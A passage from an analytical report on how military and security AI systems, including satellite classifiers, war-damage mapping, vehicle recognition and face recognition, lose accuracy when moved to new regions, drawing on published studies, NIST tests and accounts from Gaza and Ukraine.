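The linear relationship between performance on the original data and on new data does not always hold. Miller and colleagues also tested models that identify tumors in tissue slides, with one hospital held out of training. Models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one, probably because hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, the linear fit was 0.88 for models that had first learned from a large general image collection,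 but only 0.54 for models trained from scratch. A buyer can't tell in advance whether a new theater will resemble the satellite images or the hospitals. If it resembles the hospitals, even the ranking of systems may change.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Both studies are now five or six years old, and the networks they tested are small by current standards. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, repeated the FMoW-WILDS test with CLIP, a much larger network that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. After fine-tuning on the same satellite data, its scores on the 2016–2018 images compare with the original ones as follows:

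| Model | Average | Worst region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network (Koh and colleagues) | 53.0% | 32.3% | 20.7 points |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 67.1% | 47.6% | 19.5 points |
| CLIP, best location-aware version | 66.6% | 55.8% | 10.8 points |

The larger model was about 14 points better on average and 15 points better in the worst region, so the gap between the two was almost unchanged. Accuracy on the Line would predict roughly this result. Crasto and Rolf cut the gap nearly in half by giving the model the coordinates of each image. Their best version has a separate final layer for each continent and blends the layers' outputs according to how closely the image's location resembles each continent. This added only about 1 million parameters to the original 428 million. The same design with continent labels instead of coordinates reached 51.7% in the worst region, so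 the finer location detail added 4 points.

On PovertyMap, where the test countries are not in the training data, Crasto and Rolf measured the correlation between estimated and actual wealth. Ordinary training gave 0.78 overall but only 0.45 in the worse of the urban and rural groups. Their best method raised these to 0.82 and 0.57. As with land use, the overall figure is respectable but the figure for part of the population is much weaker.

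The gap has therefore narrowed, though mostly where researchers worked on it directly. CLIP dates from 2021, and stronger general models might do better. The location-aware method depends on training images from a region similar to the new one, so an army that has fought only in Ukraine has no layer suited to the Gulf.

### Forecasting the loss from a distance between countries

If accuracy drops much more in some moves than in others, it would help buyers to know which ones before they buy. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of distance between places, called GeoSpOT, and tests how well it predicts the drop. GeoSpOT is meant to rank possible moves from easy to hard and, unlike the general bound on target error, offers no guarantee.

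The researchers began by measuring the actual losses. From the FMoW data they took the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, 152,196 images in all. For each source and target they trained one model on the source country and another on the target country, then tested both in the target country. The relative loss is

loss = (accuracy of imported model − accuracy of local model) / accuracy of local model × 100%

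If the local model scores 60% and the imported one 45%, the loss is −25%. Comparing the two models in the same country matters because images from some countries are harder to classify. A raw drop in accuracy between countries would mix that difficulty with the effect of moving the model.

The next step is to describe each image by a list of numbers. An existing image network can produce the list from the picture. Alternatively, a model called GeoCLIP can produce one from the latitude and longitude alone. GeoCLIP learned from photographs on the website Flickr, together with the places where people took them, and it gives similar lists to places that tend to look alike. The difference between two images is then the angle between their lists, expressed as one minus its cosine, so that two lists pointing the same way have a difference of zero. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two kinds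 of description:

difference = λ × (difference in picture) + (1 − λ) × (difference in location)

Optimal transport combines these differences between single images into one distance between countries. It matches the images of one country to those of the other so that the total difference is as small as possible. Suppose the source and target countries each have one image of a farm and one of a port. If the two farms differ by 0.1, the two ports differ by 0.2, and each farm differs from the other country's port by 0.8, the best matching pairs farm with farm and port with port. The distance is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.15. With thousands of images, the method can also split an image's weight among several matches, and Zhang and colleagues use a fast approximation to find the best matching.

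Finally, they compared the distances with the measured losses, using a rank correlation. This is 1 if the two orderings agree exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. On the FMoW countries, the results (ignoring the sign) were:

| What the distance uses | Rank correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| GeoCLIP description of the location | 0.65 |
| Picture and GeoCLIP description | 0.62 |
| Picture only | 0.46 |
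| Kilometers between locations | 0.24 |

Plain distance predicted the losses poorly because many pairs of countries are far apart, and the losses among those pairs vary widely. Two distant countries can share a climate, a style of building or a colonial history that shaped their cities. In a separate test on Flickr photographs, Zhang and colleagues used the GeoCLIP distance to choose training countries for a model meant for Brazil. The selected countries included nearby Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal.

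When training data was limited to 2,000 images, selecting countries by any version of the distance gave a more accurate model than selecting them at random, for all three targets in the main test (China, Brazil and the United States). Adding more source countries did not always help. For the United States, whose nearest country was Canada, going up to five source countries lowered accuracy.

GeoCLIP is attractive to defense planners because it needs only coordinates, so they could compute a distance to a theater from which they have no images. That distance is a rough guide. A straight line through the FMoW results explains about 41% of the variation in losses, and on one of the other datasets, photographs of household objects, the best rank correlation was only 0.38. GeoCLIP also learned what places look like mostly in peacetime. A town's coordinates don't change after months of shelling,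 and they contain no information about the enemy's vehicles or the aircraft's camera.

### From natural disasters to Mariupol

Damage mapping is more closely related to war. Aid organizations want to know which buildings have been hit, and several groups have tested whether models can find them in cities that were not in their training data. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2024) started from four networks in the winning entry to xView2, a challenge promoted by the US Defense Department's innovation unit. The networks had been trained on satellite images of more than 800,000 buildings taken before and after 19 natural disasters, with no examples of war damage.

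The researchers applied the networks to Mariupol, comparing an image from July 2021 with one from August 2022. They covered the worst-hit 16 square kilometers and 6,310 buildings, which UN analysts and civil engineers had graded for damage. They used two versions of the task. The harder one has three classes (no damage, moderate damage, and severe damage or destruction), and the easier one only asks whether a building is damaged. The score, F1, is high only if a model finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms:

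F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

They averaged it over the classes. The zero-shot and fine-tuned columns below show the disaster networks' results before and after further training on data from Mariupol.

| Network | Three classes, zero-shot | Three classes, fine-tuned | Two classes, zero-shot | Two classes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 38% | 59% | 56% | 66% |
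| SEResNeXt | 47% | 46% | 60% | 69% |
| SENet | 43% | 42% | 57% | 54% |
| DualPathNet | 39% | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| All four combined | 44% | 58% | 65% | 67% |

The disaster networks did better than guessing, and some of what they had learned carried over well. On the easier task, their F1 for the damaged class alone was between 74% and 86% without local training and between 84% and 87% with it. Those figures probably benefit from the choice of the worst-hit area, where damage was common. The networks were much worse at grading the damage. On moderately damaged buildings they scored between 31% and 42%, which local training raised to between 67% and 72%. Shell holes and burnt-out apartments differ from flood or hurricane damage, so training on natural disasters does not prepare a network well for grading war damage.

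Training on local images did not reliably improve performance. SENet, the largest network, gained nothing overall, probably because it overfitted the small local dataset. SEResNeXt got much better at identifying moderate damage but worse at identifying severe damage, where its F1 fell from 49% to 30%. Once local labels were available, the older disaster images added surprisingly little. A ResNet trained only on Mariupol images reached 56% on the harder task, compared with 59% for one also trained on the disaster images.

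To get the fine-tuned scores, Risso and colleagues divided the area into quarters, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each quarter. The held-out quarter therefore had the same building styles, the same light and the same two satellite images as the rest. The results show what local labels add within Mariupol, but not how well the fine-tuned networks would do in Bakhmut.

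In *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery* (2026), Gapp, Henry and colleagues tested whether labels from some Ukrainian cities improve damage assessment in others. They labeled 5,075 buildings in six Ukrainian areas, including Bakhmut and Mariupol, and fine-tuned a newer model that had been trained on real and synthetic disaster images. Their method keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, which reduces both the computing required and the risk of overfitting. It improved the F1 score for damage by up to 40% in Ukrainian cities left out of the fine-tuning data.

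When the researchers fine-tuned the model on images of the city where they meant to use it, 12 labeled buildings per damage class were enough for a substantial gain. Labeling them took about half an hour. In an emergency, that might be a better use of time than a long search for the best existing model. However, the labeler must be able to see the right answer in the image, which is easier for a collapsed roof than for a camouflaged launcher.

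### From city to city within one war

The Syrian war gave an earlier test of the same problem. Mueller, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring War Destruction from Space*, trained a network to find destroyed buildings in satellite images of Aleppo, then extended it to five more cities. They report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen destroyed patch of ground a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one (0.5 would be guessing). They also report average precision, both on an artificial sample with equal numbers of destroyed and intact patches and at the real proportions:

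| City | Share destroyed | AUC | Average precision, equal numbers | Average precision, real proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 2% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Daraa | 1% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Deir ez-Zor | 3% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Hama | 4% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Homs | 8% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Raqqa | 2% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The model's ability to tell destroyed from intact patches was fairly steady across cities, but its precision varied more than fivefold when the patches appeared in their real proportions. Much of that variation came from differences in how common destruction was. In Daraa, where only 1% of patches showed destruction, most alarms were false even though the AUC was close to Aleppo's. Prevalence doesn't explain all of the variation, because Hama had higher precision than Homs despite having half its share of destroyed patches. Anyone who had seen only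 the scores from tests with equal numbers of destroyed and intact patches would have expected the model to be useful in every city.

Mueller and colleagues describe this as good generalization across Syria and report that adding the other cities slightly improved the results in Aleppo. But the training data included all six cities, so no city in the table was new to the model. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) reports that the Syrian approach performs poorly when trained on Aleppo alone and tested on the other cities. These findings suggest that much of the improvement in those cities came from including a modest number of training examples from each, as in Ukraine.

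Radar may transfer more easily than photographs because it responds to the shape and roughness of surfaces rather than their color. In *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) used free images from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite that works through cloud and at night. For each point on the ground, their model takes simple statistics, such as the mean and spread, from a year of radar readings before the invasion and compares them with the same statistics from a later three-month period. They trained it on four areas, including Mariupol and the northwest of Kyiv, and tested it on fourteen others.

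In those fourteen areas, the model found 84.6% of damaged locations, and 67.1% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 of 74.9%. This is a success in new places, though only within one country. Dietrich and colleagues increased precision to 90% by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the model then missed more than half of the damage.

Even that precision would fall in places where damage is rarer. At the higher threshold, the model detected 46.5% of damaged locations and raised a false alarm at 2.7% of undamaged ones. At those rates, only about a third of the alarms would be correct in a city where 3% of locations are damaged. Combining the readings over a whole building should remove some of the errors, so the real share may be higher. The model also marked farm fields as damaged, because it was trained only on built-up areas and plowed fields change a lot between seasons. The researchers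 discarded every alarm that did not fall on a known building, which was an easy fix because the cause was obvious on a map.

A foundation model, which learns general features from huge amounts of data before anyone assigns it a task, might be expected to travel better. Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026), in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series*, combined Sentinel-1 radar with AlphaEarth, a foundation model available on Google's mapping platform that summarizes each patch of the Earth's surface, year by year, in 64 numbers. They scored several methods on 75,825 buildings in seven Ukrainian cities:

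| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| AlphaEarth change only | 0.593 |
| Radar change only | 0.657 |
| Fixed mixture, 40% AlphaEarth and 60% radar | 0.676 |
| Learned mixture, tested in the same city | 0.686 |
| Learned mixture, tested in a city left out of training | 0.614 |

The learned mixture was the best method in a familiar city but did worse than radar alone in a new one, because it had adapted to peculiarities of the cities it was trained on. The fixed mixture scored one hundredth of a point lower in the familiar city, but its score fell much less in the new one. For the same reason, an army might reasonably prefer a simpler method with a slightly worse record. The foundation model contributed useful information, but local testing was still necessary, and none of the scores is high at this resolution.

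### From one war to another

None of these studies trains a model on one war and tests it on another, which is the experiment closest to a change of theater. Dietrich and colleagues expect their method to adapt to other regions, given enough local data for fine-tuning, but they tested it only in Ukraine. They warn that vegetation and building density will affect the results, and that distortions in the radar images make the tool less reliable in mountains.

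AlphaGalileo's *Using public satellite imagery* describes a method that Daniel Racek and colleagues published in December 2025, which looks for statistically unusual changes in radar images and needs no training on labeled examples of damage. They applied it to the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut, to Mariupol in 2022 and to Gaza from 2023, and it recovered both the pattern and the timing of the destruction in all three. This is encouraging because the places and the causes of damage differ greatly. But the method works because a collapsing building changes the radar echo wherever it stands. It does not learn what a destroyed building looks like, so it has no training that could become out of date. Finding a particular type of missile launcher cannot rely on a similar physical regularity.

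Another approach is to retrain quickly for each new region, because models transfer poorly. *HASTE* (2026) describes a platform on which analysts label a few examples in each new satellite scene, train a model for that scene and review its output. After the earthquakes on the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, its developers used it to map about 72,000 buildings across 210 square kilometers. Cloud hid 3,000 of them, and the platform flagged 8,400 of the rest as damaged. The developers have used the same process for objects other than buildings by changing only the labels. They reuse the process from one disaster to the next, not a trained model, so a vendor could have an excellent record with it and still have no finished model to sell for the next theater.

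### Military vehicles and missiles

Public tests on military objects are fewer and older. The standard radar dataset is MSTAR, which contains images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, collected by the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force in the 1990s. In the usual test, the training images were taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15 degrees. Chen, Wang and colleagues reached about 99% accuracy on this test in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (2016). On a harder test, with four vehicle types and test images taken at 30 degrees, they still reached about 96%.

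Those accuracies are impressive for a change of angle, but little else changed. The images come from the same collection program and show vehicles on open ground. Part of the accuracy may come from the ground rather than the vehicles. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Weijie Li, Wei Yang and colleagues measured how much each region of an MSTAR image contributes to a network's classification. They found that networks also use the ground around the vehicle, because its texture is correlated with the vehicle type in both the training and the test images. A network could therefore do well by recognizing the field where a T-72 was parked. That clue would be missing in a new theater, and the 99% figure doesn't show how much the network depends on it.

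A US Air Force trial produced a much worse result. Major General Daniel Simpson described it at a public event, and Patrick Tucker reported it for Defense One in December 2021. The Air Force was testing an experimental program for recognizing surface-to-surface missiles. It first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. With the second sensor's data, the program was right about 25% of the time, although its reported confidence was 90%.

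The program's false confidence is arguably more dangerous than its errors. An operator who trusted its stated confidence would expect 10 mistakes in 100 answers and get 75. Acting only on the most confident answers would not fix this, because confidence learned on one kind of image no longer indicated accuracy on another. The trial is weak evidence, though, because it rests on one official's account and has no published design. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the trial can't show which of them caused the errors. The MSTAR results suggest that a moderate change of angle does not always cause a severe loss of accuracy, and the FMoW-WILDS results suggest the same of a new satellite. But moving from an oblique view to an overhead one is a far larger change, because it hides the side of the missile and exposes the top.

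### Opponents and operators

All of these tests use images that predate the model and show subjects that were not trying to fool it. Ordinary urban growth in Africa between 2013 and 2016 was enough to make a land-use classifier fail. A missile crew that learns how the other side finds launchers can park under a bridge, cover the launcher's outline with netting or set out decoys, and will choose whichever works best. Errors against such a crew could exceed any in the tables above, even in the original theater with the original camera.

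The tests also measure the model alone, whereas most armies have a person review its output before deciding to fire. Mueller and colleagues recommend human review for damage maps, with analysts checking the alarms in cities where little is destroyed. An analyst can easily tell a plowed field from a bombed building, so an analyst working with the model may lose less accuracy in a new place than the model alone. That depends on the analyst knowing the place. Someone who has spent two years looking at Donetsk may be no better than the software at telling a Gulf fishing boat from a fast attack craft, and may accept the software's answer without checking if it shows 90% confidence.

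## Face recognition tested on different populations

Armies and police use face recognition to search for wanted people, often by comparing everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist of photographs. Moving such a system to a new theater changes the faces in front of the camera, and public tests have measured the effect directly. The largest test covers millions of people whose countries are known, which is far more public evidence than exists for any vehicle-recognition system.

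### From two photographs to a decision

To build a face recognition system, developers train a neural network on photographs labeled by identity until it can turn any face, including that of someone not in the training photographs, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The vectors should be nearly the same for two photographs of one person and clearly different for photographs of two people. To compare two photographs, the system computes a similarity score from their vectors and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold.

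The result can be wrong in two ways. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a false match. At a checkpoint, a false match may get an innocent person detained, while a missed match lets a wanted person through. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

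To set a threshold, a tester runs the system on many pairs of photos of different people and finds the score that only a chosen fraction of the pairs reach. In a NIST study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) did this with about 93 million pairs of US police mugshots. For each algorithm, they chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 3 pairs in 100,000 matched, so only the 2,800 or so most similar pairs reached it.

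That rate holds only for people like those in the mugshots. The threshold lies far out in the tail of the scores, where a small shift in scores can greatly change the false match rate. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve. A threshold with a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 is then about four standard deviations above the average. If pairs of strangers in another country score one standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold would give 129 false matches in 100,000, or 43 times as many. Retesting the same software on the original population would still give the original rate.

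Missed matches need not rise along with false matches. If pairs of photographs of the same person also score higher in the new population, fewer pairs fall below the threshold. Grother and colleagues describe a study of mugshots, led by the Florida Institute of Technology, in which African Americans had more false matches than white people but fewer missed ones. A buyer who looked only at the share of wanted people found could conclude that the system worked better on the new population.

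A different kind of photograph can also shift the scores. When Grother and colleagues applied mugshot thresholds to portraits from immigration applications, three algorithms had high false match rates for nearly every pair of countries, even though both sets were well-lit portraits. They write that in such cases "thresholds are not portable". Checkpoint video differs from identity photographs much more than these two sets differ from each other.

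### One threshold in 24 countries

The NIST study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, portraits from immigration and visa applications, and photographs taken at border crossings. To compare 24 countries, the researchers used application portraits of people born in each. Each of 126 algorithms made 195 billion comparisons between different people, always at the threshold set on the mugshots.

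False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. When comparing two people of the same sex and country, one algorithm falsely matched 0.0046% of Polish pairs and 0.24% of Vietnamese pairs, a rate about fifty times as high. False match rates were generally highest for people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Most algorithms also had false match rates two to five times higher for women than for men.

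The table compares that algorithm, from Imperial College London, with one from the Chinese company Yitu. It shows false matches per 100,000 comparisons between men aged 35 to 50 who were born in the same country. The intended number was 3.

| Country of birth | Imperial College London | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Iran | 14 | 3.7 |
| Iraq | 17 | 4.4 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 11 |
| China | 100 | 3.0 |
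| Vietnam | 150 | 11 |
| Somalia | 680 | 250 |

With the Imperial algorithm, a threshold that worked almost as intended on Ukrainian men gave nearly five times as many false matches on Iraqi men. For women of the same age, the false match rate rose almost tenfold, from 8.9 to 87. Yitu's rate for men hardly changed between the two countries. Both algorithms were among the more accurate in the study, so a buyer could not have told from overall accuracy which one could be moved from Ukraine to Iraq without a new threshold.

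The Somali rates are so high that Grother and colleagues suspected mislabeled photographs or too small a sample, but they rejected both explanations. The figure for men rests on 1.7 million comparisons among 1,974 people. Comparisons between Somalis and Ethiopians also gave high rates, which would be unlikely if the cause were the same person appearing under two names.

A vendor's headline rate may hide all of this because testers have often paired people at random. Two random people usually differ in sex, age or origin, which makes them easy to tell apart. When Grother and colleagues paired people of the same sex, age group and country, the Imperial algorithm's false match rate rose more than tenfold in each country. An army looking for Iraqi men in an Iraqi crowd mostly makes these harder comparisons.

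Missed matches depended more on how the photographs were taken. In mugshots, which US police take to a standard designed for both dark and light skin, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches. In border crossing photographs, taken quickly and in worse conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. More wanted people could therefore get through a checkpoint with a poor camera or bad light, even if the population were the same as before.

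### How much training data explains

An obvious explanation is that developers train on whatever faces they can get, so their algorithms are worse at telling other faces apart. Phillips and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2011, when they found that Western algorithms did better on Western faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian ones. But the study did not separate false matches from missed ones, so it isn't clear which error caused the difference.

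The NIST results partly support the explanation. Several algorithms developed in China, including those of Yitu, Megvii, Hikvision and Dahua, had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. High rates for East Asians are therefore avoidable. Yitu said in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals.

Other results fit less well. SenseTime and DeepGlint, two Chinese developers with accurate algorithms, had the usual high rates in East Asia. Algorithms that Grother and colleagues believed came from India and Bangladesh had no advantage on South Asian faces. Yitu's rates were also low for Iranians and Iraqis, although the photographs it described were of Chinese people. It may also have had photographs of other people.

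A developer's location is only a rough proxy for its training data. Training the same network on two different mixtures of faces would test the effect of the data directly. Grother and colleagues instead tested finished products and did not try to explain the differences. They conclude that training data, "or perhaps some other factor intrinsic to the development", can help reduce the differences. They recommend more diverse data or, where developers cannot get it, changing the quantity that training minimizes.

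A supplier's claim that it trained its system on faces from the region is therefore weak evidence that its match threshold will work there. A false match rate measured on people from that region is much stronger evidence, whatever data the system was trained on.

### NIST's continuing tests and the UK police database

NIST still tests algorithms as developers submit them. The table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, lists each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and the ratio between those two rates. The rates come from comparing people only with others of the same sex, age group and region, which excludes random pairs that are easy to tell apart. The table also gives the ratios of the East African, East Asian and South Asian rates to the Eastern European rate, but no separate ratio for the Middle East.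 The 2019 study had grouped Iran and Iraq with South Asia.

Algorithms have become much more accurate. In slides with results up to 2026, Grother shows how often Rank One Computing's algorithms miss a match at a false match rate of one in a million. He describes the gains since 2017 as broad and durable, but lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk.

British police's national database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's face recognition software, although the current version is 5.9, according to Biometric Update. Cognitec told the outlet that its upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

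The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the version the police use. The laboratory searched for 401 people, mostly from acting agencies, in a collection of about 180,000 custody images divided equally among Asian (mainly Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi in origin), Black and white men and women. In 3,510 of 3,513 searches for someone in the collection, the top candidate was the right person. But the laboratory ran those searches without a threshold, so a search for someone not in the collection would also have returned candidates.

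The next table shows the results with thresholds. A false match here means that a search for someone not in the collection returned at least one person.

| Group | False match, threshold 0.70 | False match, 0.80 | False match, 0.90 | Right person found, 0.80 | Right person found, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
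| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the system found nearly everyone in every group, but false matches were concentrated among Asian people and Black women. Figures by ethnicity alone would have hidden the difference between Black women and Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches, but the system then missed 17% of Black men, compared with 2% of Asian people.

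These rates depend on the size of the collection as well as on the people in it. At a threshold of 0.85, the test produced false matches in 0.2% of searches. The real police database has more than 19 million photographs. If comparisons were independent, the same threshold would produce false matches in about 19% of searches of a collection that size.

### How a watchlist multiplies a small error rate

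The same multiplication happens at a checkpoint, where the system compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist. If f is the false match rate and N is the number of faces on the list, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent passer-by triggers an alarm is

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^N

With a false match rate of one in a million and a watchlist of 10,000, about 1% of innocent passers-by trigger an alarm. At 30 times that rate, which is within the range of differences NIST found between countries, about 26% do. If 5,000 innocent people pass in a day, the same software, list and threshold produce about 50 false alarms in the first case and 1,300 in the second. Guards might question 50 people carefully, but with 1,300 they would probably either ignore the alarms or detain many people on almost no evidence, since few of those stopped would be wanted.

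To get back to 1% without changing the threshold, the army would have to cut the list to about 335 faces. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, points out in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that, outside Somalia, nearly all the false match rates between countries were below 1%, but this offers limited reassurance for searches of a long list. A rate of that size may be tolerable for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison. Against a list of 10,000, even a rate of 0.1% would trigger an alarm for practically everyone.

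Independence is a simplification, because some people resemble many others. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test of software from the Israeli company Corsight that searches live video. The laboratory used recordings of the same 401 people walking repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff. With a watchlist of 180,000 and a threshold of 55, which police have used in some operations, the software found 89% of those on the list. It raised seven false alerts for people not on the list, but only three people triggered them. The formula may therefore overstate how many different people are wrongly stopped, while a few are stopped repeatedly.

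### Better algorithms and local thresholds

Some algorithms do much better than average. In the 2019 study, several developers, including Idemia and NEC, submitted search algorithms for which Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positives between groups. The British government intends to use an Idemia algorithm in its new national service and, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), had it tested independently. The Home Office told Eastern Eye that the new algorithm has "no statistically significant bias". An army that buys one of the best current systems may therefore see much smaller differences than the Imperial algorithm showed between Ukraine and Iraq.

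Much of this evidence comes from Asian, Black and white people in the United States and Britain, so it bears only indirectly on the Gulf. A test can also be too small to reveal a difference. In the Corsight test at threshold 55, false alert rates were 0.54% for Black people, 0.10% for Asian people and zero for white people, but with only seven alerts the difference was not statistically significant. At threshold 40, with many more alerts, the rates were 7.0%, 3.3% and 0.3%, and the difference was clearly significant. The difference probably persists at 55 but is too small to show up in a test of 401 people.

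A difference that small may not matter in practice if the watchlist is short. The laboratory treated a difference as negligible if the false alert rate was below 1 in 1,000 even for the worst-affected group. At threshold 50, the system would have failed this test with a watchlist of 18,000, which gave Black women a rate of about 1 in 375, but passed with a list of 1,800, which lowered their rate to about 1 in 3,750. An army could likewise make a system acceptable in a new theater by searching for fewer people.

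It could also reset the threshold for the local population. This requires photographs of many local people, of both sexes and all the main age groups, from the cameras it will use. Each person must be identified correctly, because one person recorded under two names looks like a false match. By the 3/n rule, confirming a false match rate below one in a million requires about three million comparisons without a false match. Photographs of 2,500 people yield slightly more pairs than that, but each photograph appears in thousands of pairs, so they provide less evidence than three million independent comparisons. Measuring missed matches requires a second photograph of each person, preferably taken at a later date and under checkpoint conditions.

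Checking the whole system against the actual watchlist takes far less work. If 26% of innocent people triggered alarms, ten local volunteers who were not on the list would have a 95% chance of setting off at least one. By the same 3/n rule, about 300 volunteers passing without an alarm would put the rate below 1%. But the volunteers would have to resemble the people who will use the road. Three hundred soldiers from a local unit would be mostly young men, and the rate for older women could be much higher.

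Location and light affect the result even when the population stays the same. Corsight's software found 84% of the people on the list one day on Oxford Street and 93% another day at Piccadilly Circus. That spread was slightly larger than the spread across ethnic and gender groups, even though every day was bright and sunny. An army would need to repeat its check at night and in dust.

An army that sets a suitable threshold must also keep it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police forces complained when a more accurate setup produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use one they knew was biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities. Commanders in a war would be under greater pressure to do the same, because missing an attacker is usually more dangerous to their soldiers than wrongly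 detaining a civilian.

### Gaza and Ukraine

In Gaza, the Israeli military set up cameras at checkpoints on the main roads that Palestinians used to flee south, to search for people who had taken part in the October 7, 2023 attack. Most of what is publicly known comes from a *New York Times* investigation published in March 2024. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, soldiers told the newspaper that the Corsight software the military used made mistakes, particularly with grainy footage or partly hidden faces, and sometimes wrongly linked people to Hamas. The military also used Google Photos. The Intercept (2024) reported that an anonymous Israeli official said it worked better than the alternatives.

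The best-documented error involves Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet who was trying to travel to Egypt. Israeli intelligence sources said the system had scanned his face and mistakenly matched it to a list of wanted people, according to Israel Hayom (2024). Soldiers arrested and beat him, and the military later released him without charge.

These accounts show that false matches occurred and that at least one led to an arrest. They do not give the number of people scanned, the length of the list, the threshold or the number of false alarms, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The 10% error rate that the Lieber Institute cites is for Lavender, a separate system that recommended people for attack. The accounts also do not show that the software does worse on Palestinian faces than on others, since the soldiers blamed the quality of the images.

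The British test of Corsight's software can't supply the missing rate because it covered Asian, Black and white people in Britain and used a watchlist of good custody photographs. The accounts from Gaza also don't identify the software version used there, which may differ from the one the laboratory tested.

Ukraine has used facial recognition from Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet. In March 2022 the company offered Ukraine free use of its service, including more than two billion images from the Russian social network VKontakte, to screen people at checkpoints and identify the dead. UNC School of Law's *Ukraine's Defense Ministry Uses Controversial Facial Recognition Software* describes the offer and cites a US Department of Energy report that found the technology may be less effective on the dead. Ukrainian officials matched photographs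 of dead Russian soldiers to social media profiles and messaged their families. Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital transformation minister, said families had claimed a high share of the remains, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*.

Those claims are some evidence that many of the matches were correct, because a family can recognize its own son. They don't give an error rate, since a family that received the wrong photograph may never have replied. They also don't cover living people wrongly stopped at checkpoints.

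Clearview says its algorithm can identify people with 99.85% accuracy, according to *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*. That figure was not measured in Ukraine, and a single number can't describe both false matches and missed matches. If the remaining 0.15% were the false match rate, a search of two billion images would return three million wrong faces, so it presumably measures something else. For only one such search in a hundred to return a wrong face, the false match rate would have to be about 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm even with 195 billion error-free comparisons.

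A person therefore has to check the candidates that a search of so many images returns. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said in an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database that six Ukrainian agencies had access and that the company trained users to verify a match by other signs, such as a tattoo. Whether an identification succeeds then depends partly on the user and on what the person being identified has posted online.

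Even an error rate measured in Ukraine would mostly reflect performance on Ukrainian and Russian faces. Many algorithms in NIST's 2019 study had false match rates close to the intended level on Eastern Europeans, so the same software could perform worse in East Africa or East Asia than it did in this war. Ukraine also had an unusually large collection of photographs of its enemy. The software would identify fewer people, however accurate its comparisons were, if the opposing soldiers rarely posted photographs of themselves online.

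## How combat success rates are counted

A combat success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but soldiers have to decide afterwards which events were attempts, which of them succeeded, and whether their own weapon was the cause. They have no equivalent of the list of known identities that face recognition tests start from. If they decide wrongly, the rate is wrong even for the theater it came from, and reweighting it for another theater does not remove the error.

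### The Patriot missile in 1991

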